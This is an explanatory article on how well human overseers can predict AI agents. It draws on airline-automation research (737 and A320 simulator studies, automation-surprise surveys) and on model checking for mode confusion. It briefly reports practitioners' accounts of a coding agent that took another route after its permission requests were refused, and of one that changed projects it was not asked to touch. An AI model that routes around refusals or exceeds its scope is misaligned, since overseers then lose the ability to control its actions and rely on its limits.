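# Measuring how predictable AI agent behaviour is to the humans who oversee it

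## What does it mean for an overseer to predict an agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as editing files or sending messages, with little or no human input at each step. Its overseer is the person who is responsible for watching it and can approve, correct or stop its actions. Often the overseer is also the user who set the task. An agent's predictability is how well a given overseer, with given information, can say in advance what it will do. Psychologists and engineers began studying a version of this problem in the 1980s, with airline pilots and their automated cockpits. Researchers now study the predictability of language models and the agents that run on them.

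Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to remove unused code from a project. The agent finds an old configuration file that nothing else in the project refers to, and it can edit the file, delete it, or stop and ask. A script on another machine reads that file every night. The developer knows this, but the agent can only find out by asking. If the developer can tell beforehand that the agent tends to delete such files without asking, they can easily protect this one.

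### When anticipation matters

The developer first needs to predict the agent's behaviour before the run starts, when choosing permissions. A permission covers situations that have not come up yet, so granting one means guessing what the agent will do in them. The guess is bound to be rough because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a system whose purpose is flexibility.

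People still have to guess what an agent will do when they set limits on it in advance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents and surveyed 115, and about half of the survey respondents said they constrain agents in advance. One interviewee had given an agent access to an entire workspace while asking it to change a single project. The agent broke no rule, but it also changed other projects, which the interviewee had not foreseen. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers working with software agents felt they had little control over how an agent worked, even with settings and instructions in place.

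During the run, an overseer has to decide what to pay attention to. An agent may take hundreds of steps, many in the background. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways these interactions fail, notes that this gives users fewer chances to see what is happening. An overseer who cannot read everything needs some idea of when the risky step is coming. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, nearly two thirds of respondents said they check a permission request more carefully when it is unexpected, which only helps if they already had some expectation of what the agent would do.

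About half of the respondents instead wait until the agent finishes and review the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing outputs misses errors and that some actions cannot be undone. In the clean-up example, the finished code could look tidy and pass all its tests even though the configuration file was missing.

Overseers also need to predict an agent to decide when to step in. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human control redressed* that a person who cannot predict a malfunction cannot intervene in time. Stopping an agent also takes time and may leave the work half done, so the overseer has to compare that with what the agent would have done if left alone. Even when refusing a request, the overseer has to predict what the agent will do next. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had turned down several requests from a coding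 agent, which then stopped asking and tried another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the limits behind the refusals.

The EU AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand such a system's relevant capacities and limitations, detect "unexpected performance", and override or halt the system. The article does not mention prediction, but to detect unexpected performance, overseers need some expectation of how the system will perform. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

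### Four things that people call predictability

The word covers several different questions, which the clean-up task makes easy to tell apart:

- Will the agent delete the configuration file, edit it, or ask?
- Will the clean-up succeed?
- If the developer runs the same kind of clean-up on two hundred projects, in how many will the agent delete something still in use?
- How sure is the agent that its own work is right?

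In action prediction, a human overseer says which action the agent will take next, or would take in a described situation. In outcome prediction, the overseer says whether the agent will succeed, without saying how. To answer the question about two hundred projects, the overseer has to predict a frequency, and may do this well while having no idea about any single project.

The agent's confidence is a judgement the system makes about itself. It may be useful evidence for the overseer, but it can be completely unrelated to what the overseer expects. An agent that is 95% sure the file is junk, but says so only after deleting it, surprises the developer as much as an unsure one would. An agent that is often unsure, and always asks when it is, would be easy to predict.

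The most developed definition in the AI literature concerns outcomes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people or programs can anticipate a system's "key validity indicators", meaning measurable results such as performance or safety. The definition does not require forecasting the system's full behaviour, because users often want a system to produce things they could not have produced themselves. They can also predict that a marketing speech will contain nothing offensive without predicting each sentence. Kandul and colleagues also tested predictions of outcomes in their experiment. People watched part of a simulated spacecraft landing and guessed whether it would succeed, but did not have to say what the pilot would do next.

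This can be too coarse for an overseer, because permissions apply to actions, and an agent can reach a good outcome in a way its user would have forbidden. But the definition allows almost any measurable indicator, including "deletes a file that nobody asked it to delete", and forecasting that indicator is close to forecasting an action.

### Predictable to whom?

A simple program might tidy a folder by adding up the character codes in each file's name and deleting the file if the total is odd. The program is deterministic, so it always does the same thing when given the same file. But the deletions look arbitrary to a user who has watched it process forty files, and that user can predict what it will do with the next file little better than chance, while a colleague who has read the source code predicts correctly every time.

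The other program rolls a virtual die for each file and deletes the file on a six. Reading the source code does not help anyone predict whether a particular file will be deleted. But over 600 files, anyone who knows about the die can expect about 100 deletions, with the count falling between 82 and 118 about 95% of the time. People can therefore forecast the random program's total fairly well, even though the deterministic program baffles its user.

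*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) uses the standard terms for the two obstacles. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from not having seen or learned enough, and more observation can reduce it. It is aleatory when it comes from randomness in the system itself, which observation cannot remove. The user of the first program faces epistemic uncertainty, and everyone faces aleatory uncertainty with the second. Real agents usually present both, which makes it hard for an overseer to know whether watching a few more runs would help.

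*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this dependence on the observer into its mathematics. In its simplest form, a system's unpredictability is

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[ S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \right]$$

Here *i* is the task, *s* is the system and *u* is the user. *V* is the indicator of interest, such as success, and *v* is its actual value. The forecaster, *p* with a hat, gives a probability for each possible value, and *S* is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets further from what happened. The average is over the tasks that come up. The set *F* with the subscript *b* contains the forecasters available within some budget of data, time and computing power, and the minimum selects the best one. The same system may therefore become more predictable if the set is enlarged.

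The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which performs at 62.5% on average. One does worse as roads get more winding, another as fog thickens, and a simple forecaster that uses a single feature can predict either of them well. The performance of two others depends on both features together, so the forecaster predicts them badly unless it uses both. No simple formula based on those features captures the performance of the last two. The six systems are equally good on average, but a passenger could choose sensible journeys for only some of them.

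The minimum in the formula describes how well the best forecaster in the set could predict the agent with the resources allowed. An overseer is seldom that forecaster. A developer with a log file and five minutes to spare will usually do worse, and whether the configuration file survives depends on how well the developer predicts. Predictability is therefore a property of the agent and the overseer together.

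### Explanation, consistency, trust and good behaviour

Predictability is easily confused with several related ideas, of which explainability is perhaps the closest. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel to show that explaining a failure afterwards is different from being able to anticipate it. Kandul and colleagues add that prediction does not require explanation, since a person can forecast a system's performance from its past accuracy without knowing how it works.

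Work on robot planning makes a finer distinction. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) calls a plan explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and predictable if the observer can tell which plan the agent is carrying out. If a robot can cross a grid to a known goal by several equally short routes, each route looks sensible, but the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take. An odd first move that leaves only one way onward makes the rest of the journey predictable, even though the route looks strange. (The paper uses "legible" for plans that reveal which of several goals the robot is pursuing.) The deletion of the configuration file could easily be explicable but unpredicted, if the developer did not expect it but can see afterwards why an agent would do it.

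Consistency is the tendency to give the same result when a task is repeated. It helps an observer predict behaviour on a task they have already seen, but it helps much less with a new task, as the program with the character codes shows.

Trusting an agent, or feeling able to predict it, is different from being able to predict it. Schuff and colleagues had 200 people study examples from a small program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then predict its labels for new sentences. Some participants got versions with random noise in the program's scoring. More noise made their predictions worse, but they felt no less able to predict. Higher trust was associated with less accurate prediction. The program only adds up scores for individual words, so the size of these effects may not carry over to agents, but the experiment shows that overseers' own sense of how well they can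 predict is a poor substitute for a test. There is some reason to suspect that coding-agent users also overestimate their understanding. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, while 62.6% expressed doubt about the actions agents claimed to be taking.

Predictability also does not mean good behaviour. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable under the formula above, because a forecaster that always predicts failure incurs no penalty. An agent that deletes every unreferenced file, on every project, is predictably harmful. The developer can still guard against it, by protecting those files or not using the agent, more easily than against an agent that deletes them occasionally for no visible reason. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore treats predictability as something to weigh together with performance,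 and suggests mapping the conditions under which a system works reliably so that people can use it only under those conditions.

### Mental models and looking ahead

People predict a system using a mental model, a working idea of how it behaves that lets them answer questions like "what will it do if...?" They build it from experience, instructions and analogy, and it can be wrong in ways they don't notice for a long time. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in a proposal for a workshop on mental models in human-AI interaction, give the example of .gitignore, a file in which programmers list the files that their version-control software should leave out of its records. A user may assume that a coding agent cannot read those files either. The assumption seems natural, but a user who acts on it may send sensitive data to an outside company.

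A good mental model is of limited use to an overseer who has lost track of the present situation. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley described situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, as having three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In the clean-up, the overseer perceives from the log that the agent has opened the configuration file, understands that it is checking whether anything uses the file, and projects that it will find nothing and delete the file within the next few steps. Prediction is the third level. It depends on the first two, but they are not enough, because an overseer can understand every line of a log and still have no idea what the agent will do next.

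People who feel well informed about a program do not necessarily predict it well either. Schuff and colleagues also asked their participants how transparent, understandable and predictable the program seemed, using an established questionnaire based on situation awareness theory. They found no significant link between the questionnaire scores and how well participants predicted the program.

Aviation research has terms for failures of projection. A mode is a system state that affects how the system responds to a given input or situation. For example, a coding agent may ask before each change in one mode but not in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as doing what would suit one mode while the device is in another. This requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine whose response depends on it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces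 such problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and difficulty predicting behaviour. These causes correspond closely to the three levels of situation awareness.

"Automation surprise" is a broader term, which Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* uses for an automated system behaving differently than its operator expects. The operator typically notices only once something looks wrong, as the developer would on finding that the nightly script had failed.

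## What happened when pilots were asked to predict their automation?

Airline pilots supervise automation that can change its own mode. Their main tool is the flight management system, a group of linked computers that can fly an aircraft along a programmed route for most of a journey. Pilots type the route into a keyboard unit, or dial a target such as an altitude into a panel and press a button to choose the mode for reaching it. Short labels on a display show which modes are active.

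### How the system changes mode by itself

Some mode changes happen automatically when the aircraft reaches a target. Suppose a pilot sets the system to climb to 10,000 feet. Near that height, the system levels the aircraft off and switches from its climb mode to one that holds the altitude. If a controller then clears the aircraft to 15,000 feet, the pilot has to enter the new altitude and engage a climb mode again. A pilot who missed the automatic switch may only enter the altitude and wonder why the aircraft stays level.

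Other changes protect the aircraft. In vertical speed mode, the pilot sets a rate of climb for the system to hold. If the rate is too steep, the aircraft slows down. Before it becomes dangerously slow, the system drops the chosen rate and switches to "level change" mode, which maintains a safe airspeed. The rate of climb can then change sharply even though nobody has touched the controls.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked pilots of the Boeing 737-300 to describe occasions when the system had surprised them. They received 135 replies, which included 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded, most often from vertical speed to level change. Another 38 reports concerned the logic of automatic descents. In one, a controller had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the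 cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

A pilot can operate the system by knowing which inputs produce the result they want, but to anticipate it they also need to know what triggers each automatic change, how close the aircraft is to triggering one, and what the next mode will do. These skills develop at different speeds. Sarter and Woods watched ten crews train for the 737-300, and most had mastered the basics after the first few sessions. In later sessions, the crews' errors and questions were about how the modes interacted.

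The effect of an input can also depend on the state of the aircraft. Sarter and Woods discuss an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Because it was so close, the selection also activated "open descent", a mode that idled the engines and ignored the programmed altitude limits. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to the old target, so had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew worked out what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

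### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods used the problems from the survey and the training sessions to design an experiment. Twenty airline pilots each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator, with an instructor playing both the other pilot and air traffic control. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training.

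The flight included ordinary tasks, a few failures and many questions. During quiet phases, while the simulation kept running, the pilots had to say which mode label would appear next or how the system would behave in a situation the simulation did not include. These action predictions had known right answers because the system follows fixed rules. An observer behind the pilots recorded everything on a sheet that listed the possible responses in advance.

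The pilots were good at operating the system. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with the main routine tasks, such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an approach. But more than 14 fell short on each of seven other items, most of which required them to predict what the system would do or explain how it worked.

One item concerned the autothrottle, which controls engine power. During takeoff in the 737-300 it works like this:

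1. The pilot pushes the throttle levers part of the way forward and presses a button. The autothrottle then moves the levers to takeoff thrust, and the display reads "N1", a measure of engine speed.
2. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle keeps driving the levers towards that setting. If the pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again.
3. At 64 knots the label changes to "THR HOLD", for throttle hold. The autothrottle now leaves the levers alone, so they stay wherever the pilot puts them.

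A pilot who abandons the takeoff at 80 knots can therefore just pull the levers back. At 40 knots, the pilot also has to disconnect the autothrottle, or the engines may return to takeoff thrust while the pilot is trying to stop.

Just before takeoff, the pilots had to describe how they would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected, which would have been adequate above 64 knots but not at 40. Even when asked directly whether they would also disconnect it, only three of the 16 realised they had left something out. Two others were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand, just in case. Of the four who had answered correctly, one thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

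Nobody aborted a takeoff, so the result concerns what pilots said they would do. Some argued afterwards that a pilot with a hand on the levers might feel them move and hold them back. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots would do this in time if they did not expect the levers to move.

The pilots also had to predict the labels that would appear during the takeoff run. Five predicted both of the important ones, N1 and THR HOLD, and only one predicted the entire sequence. Nine named only N1, three named only THR HOLD, and three named neither. So only eight of the 20 named THR HOLD, which means the levers will now stay put. A pilot might understand the autothrottle and still forget a label's name, so this is a harder test than the aborted takeoff, but the two results are consistent.

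Several other questions were about the landing. Only five pilots knew the height at which the go-around mode, used to break off a landing, becomes available. Seven could not name any way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams, and another seven gave some methods that work and some that do not. A pilot might need to leave that mode immediately to avoid another aircraft.

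Sarter and Woods also switched off the glideslope, the beam that guides the descent, at about 3,000 feet. The only sign on the main display was that some markings disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at the display. When asked what the loss would mean, 54% answered correctly, but only 15% knew how the effects would differ below 1,500 feet. (These percentages fit a group of 13 pilots, so Sarter and Woods probably did not put the question to all 20.)

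Airline experience helped with some predictions. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew that too steep a climb in vertical speed mode would make the system change modes, but none of the six trainees did. The trainees also more often entered a new target and forgot to engage the mode needed to reach it. But the two groups differed clearly on only three tasks, and the aborted takeoff was not one of them. Aborted takeoffs at low speed are rare, so a pilot can fly for years without discovering that they are wrong about what the autothrottle would do.

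The pilots seemed unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods judged that the pilots, especially the experienced ones, made more mistakes than would have been expected from the earlier survey. But they did not ask the pilots to rate their confidence in each answer, so the extent of the overconfidence is unknown.

### More autonomy in the Airbus A320

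The 737-300 belonged to an early generation of automated cockpits. Sarter and Woods later studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority and does more without instructions. They collected pilots' accounts of surprises and then simulated complete flights. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports that pilots in the simulation still made mode errors and were still surprised. There were also more opportunities for them to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the system acted more independently and its parts were more closely coupled.

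A mode error on a simple device does no harm until the user presses something, but an autonomous system can carry on in the wrong mode while the pilot does nothing. The pilot's error is then failing to step in.

Pilots who have misunderstood the automation often have little time to respond. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement, for instance when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays, which would have given them more warning. They found surprises most likely when the automation acts without an instruction just beforehand, the pilot's mental model has gaps, and the displays give little indication of what the system is doing or will do next. In the aborted takeoff, an autothrottle that pushes the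 levers forward again would meet the first condition, and the gap in most of the pilots' mental models would meet the second.

### Explaining five surprises

Twenty pilots are too few to show which kinds of behaviour people find hardest to understand. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave questionnaires to 202 airline pilots and could use 178. They described to each pilot three of five events in which a properly working system had surprised a crew, and asked what could have caused each one. They counted an answer as acceptable if it gave an accurate cause, even if it didn't explain how that cause led to the behaviour.

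| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam leading to the runway, then came back to it from the other side | It met the beam too fast or at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | It had already entered a mode for capturing the old altitude and did not respond to the new one | 49% |
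| Flew straight ahead after takeoff when the pilot commanded a turn | The system does not allow turns below a certain height | 48% |
| Ignored the approach to a newly assigned runway | The change left a gap in the flight plan, so the computer kept the last heading | 29% |
| Missed an altitude limit during a programmed descent | The computer's hidden calculations depended on position, speed and height | 21% |

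(The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but those figures match numbers of pilots in its results table. The percentages in the table run from 21% to 83%.)

Pilots did best on the event where a human pilot would have had the same difficulty as the automation. Anyone flying by hand who meets the beam too fast will also overshoot it, so pilots could reason from their own experience. Manual flight has no equivalent of a mode that stops responding to a new altitude. The hardest events involved data and calculations inside the flight computer that pilots could not easily see. Mauro and colleagues attribute the pattern to the growing complexity of the automation. But across these five events, complexity varies along with how much a pilot can see and how closely the machine resembles a human pilot, so the study cannot separate the effects of the three.

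Here too, experience made no detectable difference to how well pilots explained the events, whether measured by rank or by flying hours. The captains had flown about 10,900 hours on average and the first officers about 2,400. But pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable tended to give better explanations. Schuff and colleagues found no such link, perhaps because their participants were new to the program. Pilots who have used a system for years may have a somewhat better idea of how well they understand it.

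Explaining an event afterwards is a different task from predicting it. Pilots answering the questionnaire already know that something odd has happened and only have to find a cause, whereas pilots in flight have to anticipate the event. A pilot might also have learned from experience that late runway changes cause trouble without knowing why. So the percentages measure the quality of pilots' mental models and give only indirect evidence about their predictions. Later researchers studied prediction more directly by comparing formal models of the pilot's knowledge with models of the machine.

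### How often surprises happen

These misunderstandings come to light in routine flying. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each was surprised by the automation about three times a year. The typical respondent flew 28 flights a month, which makes roughly one surprise every 110 flights. Surprises were more frequent among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex control modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours.

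Most of the surprises did little harm. In 90% of cases, the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years.

These surprises include only the wrong expectations that pilots noticed and remembered. Sixteen of the 20 pilots in the simulator had a mistaken idea about aborting a takeoff, but a pilot who had never had to abort one at low speed would not have reported it in a survey. Pilots can therefore report few surprises and still make poor predictions about rare situations.

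### Complacency or a wrong mental model?

Researchers disagree about why surprises happen. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey emphasise complacency. When automation usually works well, pilots trust it too much and check it less, so they lose track of what it is doing. Complacency is also a general problem with reliable automation, whether or not it causes surprises. Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field emphasise sense-making. They argue that pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and are surprised when the evidence no longer fits that understanding and they have to revise it. The two explanations call for different remedies, because more vigilance will not help a pilot who watches the display closely but misunderstands it.

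*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) used the survey of Dutch pilots to test the two accounts against each other. If complacency were the main cause, the paper reasoned, a surprise should greatly reduce a pilot's trust in the automation, an alarm or a colleague should usually reveal the problem, and pilots should blame excessive trust or poor situation awareness. The sense-making account predicts that trust may survive, that pilots will notice the mismatch themselves, and that they will blame a lack of knowledge.

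The pilots' answers seemed to fit the sense-making explanation better. Trust had not changed for 59% of them, and 89% had discovered the surprise themselves, while 7% learned of it from an alerting system and 5% from the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker also concluded that a lack of understanding was a more common cause of surprise than excessive trust.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, most obviously because the survey asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Someone who says this has almost always just noticed something odd, so the wording of the question largely explains why pilots so often reported discovering the surprise themselves. The survey also could not capture surprises that nobody noticed.

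Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 automation surprises that airline crews had reported to a US safety database in 2012. Pilots were the first to detect 78% of them. Air traffic controllers noticed 20% of all the surprises, and 69% of the deviations from course, before the pilots or at the same time. In 64% of all cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Such reports probably overrepresent events that a controller spotted, so they do not give the true rate at which pilots notice errors themselves either. But they show that pilots are much less reliable at noticing some kinds of error than the survey suggests.

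The finding about trust is also hard to interpret. One pilot was surprised when the aircraft turned back towards an earlier point on the route after the crew programmed a new approach, but immediately understood why. There was no malfunction to damage anyone's trust, and a complacent pilot could have had the same experience. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that people's reports of their own trust are an imperfect measure, particularly when given after the event.

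The percentages for causes also use two different denominators. Pilots could choose several causes, and they gave 315 for 180 surprises. The 63% for "system malfunction" is a share of the surprises, but the 12% for excessive trust (38 mentions) is a share of the causes given. As a share of the surprises, excessive trust would be 21%, and poor situation awareness (25 mentions) would rise from 8% to 14%.

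This affects the comparison with "lack of knowledge", which the paper puts at 19%. That figure is probably a share of surprises. If it and the 24% for wrong manual input were shares of reasons, the five causes mentioned would account for about 312 of the 315 reasons, leaving almost none for the rest of the list. If the 19% is a share of surprises, pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. On a separate question about surprises in general, however, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher, at 3.1 to 2.9 on a six-point scale.

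The case for sense-making therefore depends heavily on what pilots meant by "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker interpret it as a misunderstanding of the system, since certified aircraft systems seldom break. This is plausible for many of the cases. Trippe and Mauro identified a trigger in 213 of their incidents. A pilot's action triggered 66% of these, often while the pilot was trying to follow a controller's instruction, but the automation or another technical system apparently triggered 24%. Some of the malfunctions reported in the Dutch survey were probably real, but nobody checked which ones.

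The simulator study offers better evidence that misunderstanding matters. Sarter and Woods questioned the pilots directly, at quiet moments, so a lapse in monitoring cannot explain why 16 of them described the wrong way to abort a takeoff. The slow reactions to the missing glideslope, though, could have come from too little attention, a poor display or both. Misunderstanding and lapses in monitoring probably each explain part of the problem, and a pilot with a wrong mental model may also have stopped checking that model because the system usually works.

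### How far the pilot studies reach

The simulator study came closest to measuring prediction itself. The pilots had to give their answers before an event happened, with the instruments in front of them, and Sarter and Woods could check those answers against the system's actual rules. They also tested routine tasks on the same flight and found that these pilots could operate the system well and still be unable to predict what it would do.

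However, with only 20 pilots, the 80% failure rate on the aborted takeoff is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The pilots were volunteers, and one observer recorded their answers live without video, so nobody could independently rescore them. The 737-300 and early A320 are also old designs, and manufacturers and airlines have had decades since then to change displays and training.

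Sarter and Woods also chose questions they expected to be difficult, based on their earlier research into where pilots struggled. This was a sensible way to find gaps in pilots' understanding during a one-hour flight, but the failure rates apply only to those trouble spots. Measuring how often pilots mispredict their automation in general would require questioning them at random moments of ordinary flights, which none of these studies did.

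## Can surprises be found by comparing the operator's model with the machine?

Questioning pilots in a simulator reveals only the gaps in their understanding that researchers think to ask about. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began using programs to search for these gaps. They wrote down the rules by which a machine changes mode and the rules its operator believes it follows, then had a program trace both through every possible sequence of events. Wherever the two sets of rules led to different modes, an operator with those beliefs could be surprised.

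Comparing the operator's model with the machine only works if someone can list the machine's rules. Autopilots meet this condition fairly well. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who developed one version of the method, write in *Pilot autopilot interaction* (2000) that logical statements make up more than 80% of the code in modern automatic flight control systems, and continuous equations make up the rest.

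### How the comparison works

Both descriptions are state machines. A state machine lists the possible states and, for each state, the events that lead out of it and the state each event leads to. Some events are the operator's actions, such as pressing a button, while others happen without the operator, such as the aircraft nearing its target altitude.

A program starts the two state machines in matching states, feeds each possible event to both, and records the resulting pairs of states. It repeats this from each new pair until it finds no more. If the two states in a pair don't match, the program prints the events that led there. This kind of exhaustive search is called model checking.

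An operator's model can leave out a great deal without being wrong, since nobody needs to know about an internal state that makes no difference to them. The analyst therefore also has to specify which states count as matching. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, name three kinds of mismatch that Degani and Heymann search for:

- In an error state, the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another.
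- In a blocking state, the machine can change mode in a way that the operator's model leaves out.
- In an augmenting state, the operator's model includes a change that the machine will not make.

*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, gives a telephone example that fits the last description. A caller puts a friend on hold to ring the emergency services, then wants to put the emergency operator on hold to pass advice back to the friend. Some phones do not allow emergency calls to be put on hold, so the caller cannot do this.

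### A worked example

This example uses an invented agent tool with two modes, "ask before each edit" and "edit freely". In the first mode, the tool shows each proposed edit in a prompt with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Yes to all". The operator can change the mode by hand with a separate switch.

"Yes to all" approves the edit and switches the tool to "edit freely" mode without displaying a message. The operator thinks it approves only the changes shown in the prompt.

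The tables below give the next state for each event. "Ask" means the tool is in the asking mode with no prompt open, "Prompt" means a prompt is open, and "Free" means the tool makes edits immediately. A dash means the event cannot happen or has no effect.

What the tool does:

| State | Agent proposes an edit | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes to all" | Mode switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Prompt | – | – | – | Free |
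| Prompt | – | Ask | Ask | Free | – |
| Free | Free | – | – | – | Ask |

What the operator believes it does:

| State | Agent proposes an edit | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes to all" | Mode switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Prompt | – | – | – | Free |
| Prompt | – | Ask | Ask | Ask | – |
| Free | Free | – | – | – | Ask |

The tables differ in one cell. Starting with both in Ask, the search has seven steps to check: two from Ask, three from Prompt and two from Free. Six of them lead to another matching pair. The other gives this sequence:

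| Event | Tool | Operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ask | Ask |
| Agent proposes an edit | Prompt | Prompt |
| Operator answers "Yes to all" | Free | Ask |
| Agent proposes another edit | Free (edit made) | Prompt |

The tool and the operator's model disagree from the second event onwards, which is an error state. But nothing looks wrong until the third event, when the agent makes an edit and no prompt appears. The operator may not notice even then. If they press the mode switch before they notice, meaning to let the agent edit freely, they will turn the prompts back on.

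The developer could make the two tables identical by changing "Yes to all" so that it approves only the edit on the screen. Or the developer could relabel the button "Yes, and stop asking", which would correct the operator's table without changing how the tool behaves, provided the operator reads the label.

### The altitude-capture surprise

Rushby tried the method on a surprise from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. A captain flying an MD-88 had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. When he set that altitude, this switched on "altitude capture", which makes the aircraft level off at the chosen height. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot automatically entered a levelling-off mode and switched altitude capture off, since the new mode made it unnecessary. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into vertical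 speed mode with altitude capture still off, so nothing was set to stop the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain intervened.

The only warning was that a label disappeared from a display. A pilot had a tenth of a second to react, so even one staring at the label would have been too late.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the mode *m* controlling the climb and whether capture was on, *c*. The pilot's model needed only one, *u*, for whether the pilot believes that the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. The two descriptions agree when

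$$u \iff \big(c \ \text{ or } \ m = \text{levelling off}\big)$$

In 0.24 seconds, the search found a sequence of three events that breaks this rule: the pilot switches capture on, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed mode. These were the essential steps in the simulator incident.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the problem by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping capture on until the aircraft reaches the target altitude. When Rushby made this change and ran the search again, it found another mismatch. Pressing "altitude hold" on the way up now switched capture off, while the pilot's model still had it on. Rushby changed the design so that holding an altitude only suspends capture.

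The next search found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling-off would believe they had cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby disabled the button during that phase, and the search then covered all seven reachable states without finding a mismatch. Rushby did not think this was obviously the right solution, however.

This demonstration used a description of the autopilot that Rushby could not say matched the real one, and the original surprise was already known. More impressively, the search found a problem in the repaired design that Leveson and Palmer had not reported, although they had warned that their repair might have side effects.

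*Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) provides similar evidence from a more realistic specification. The formal analysis started with 19 known ways for a flight guidance system to enter one of its default modes and found two more. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but people familiar with the specification had missed them. The analysis did not include a model of the pilot, so it could show where to look for confusion but not whether a pilot would be confused.

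### Displays and forgetful operators

Operators also lose track of things. Rushby represented this with a rule that could flip the pilot's belief about capture at any moment. He then added a light showing whether capture was on, and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. The search then found no case in which the pilot's belief was wrong immediately after the pilot acted.

Rushby thought agreement really mattered only at those moments, because pilots need to predict the consequences of their own actions. That standard is too weak for an agent tool. In the worked example, the harmful step is the agent's edit, and an agent could change forty files between two operator actions. A mode indicator that the operator checks only before acting would not prevent this.

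A machine's display can contribute to surprises. Bolton and colleagues describe a check on a pump that delivers medicine into a patient's vein. The top line of its screen was supposed to show one of three messages whenever medicine was flowing. The check showed that pressing a function key could replace the message with another while the pump was still running.

### Where does the operator's model come from?

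The search depends on the beliefs that the analyst writes down. Rushby argues that these need not be the beliefs of any particular pilot, because a design that conflicts with a plausible model, such as one taken from training materials, deserves attention. Bredereke and Lankenau quote his view that most reported surprises come from automation so poorly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". But most of the pilots tested by Sarter and Woods got the rule about aborting a takeoff below 64 knots wrong, even though it is short and clear. A search using a model taken from the manual would miss that kind of mistake.

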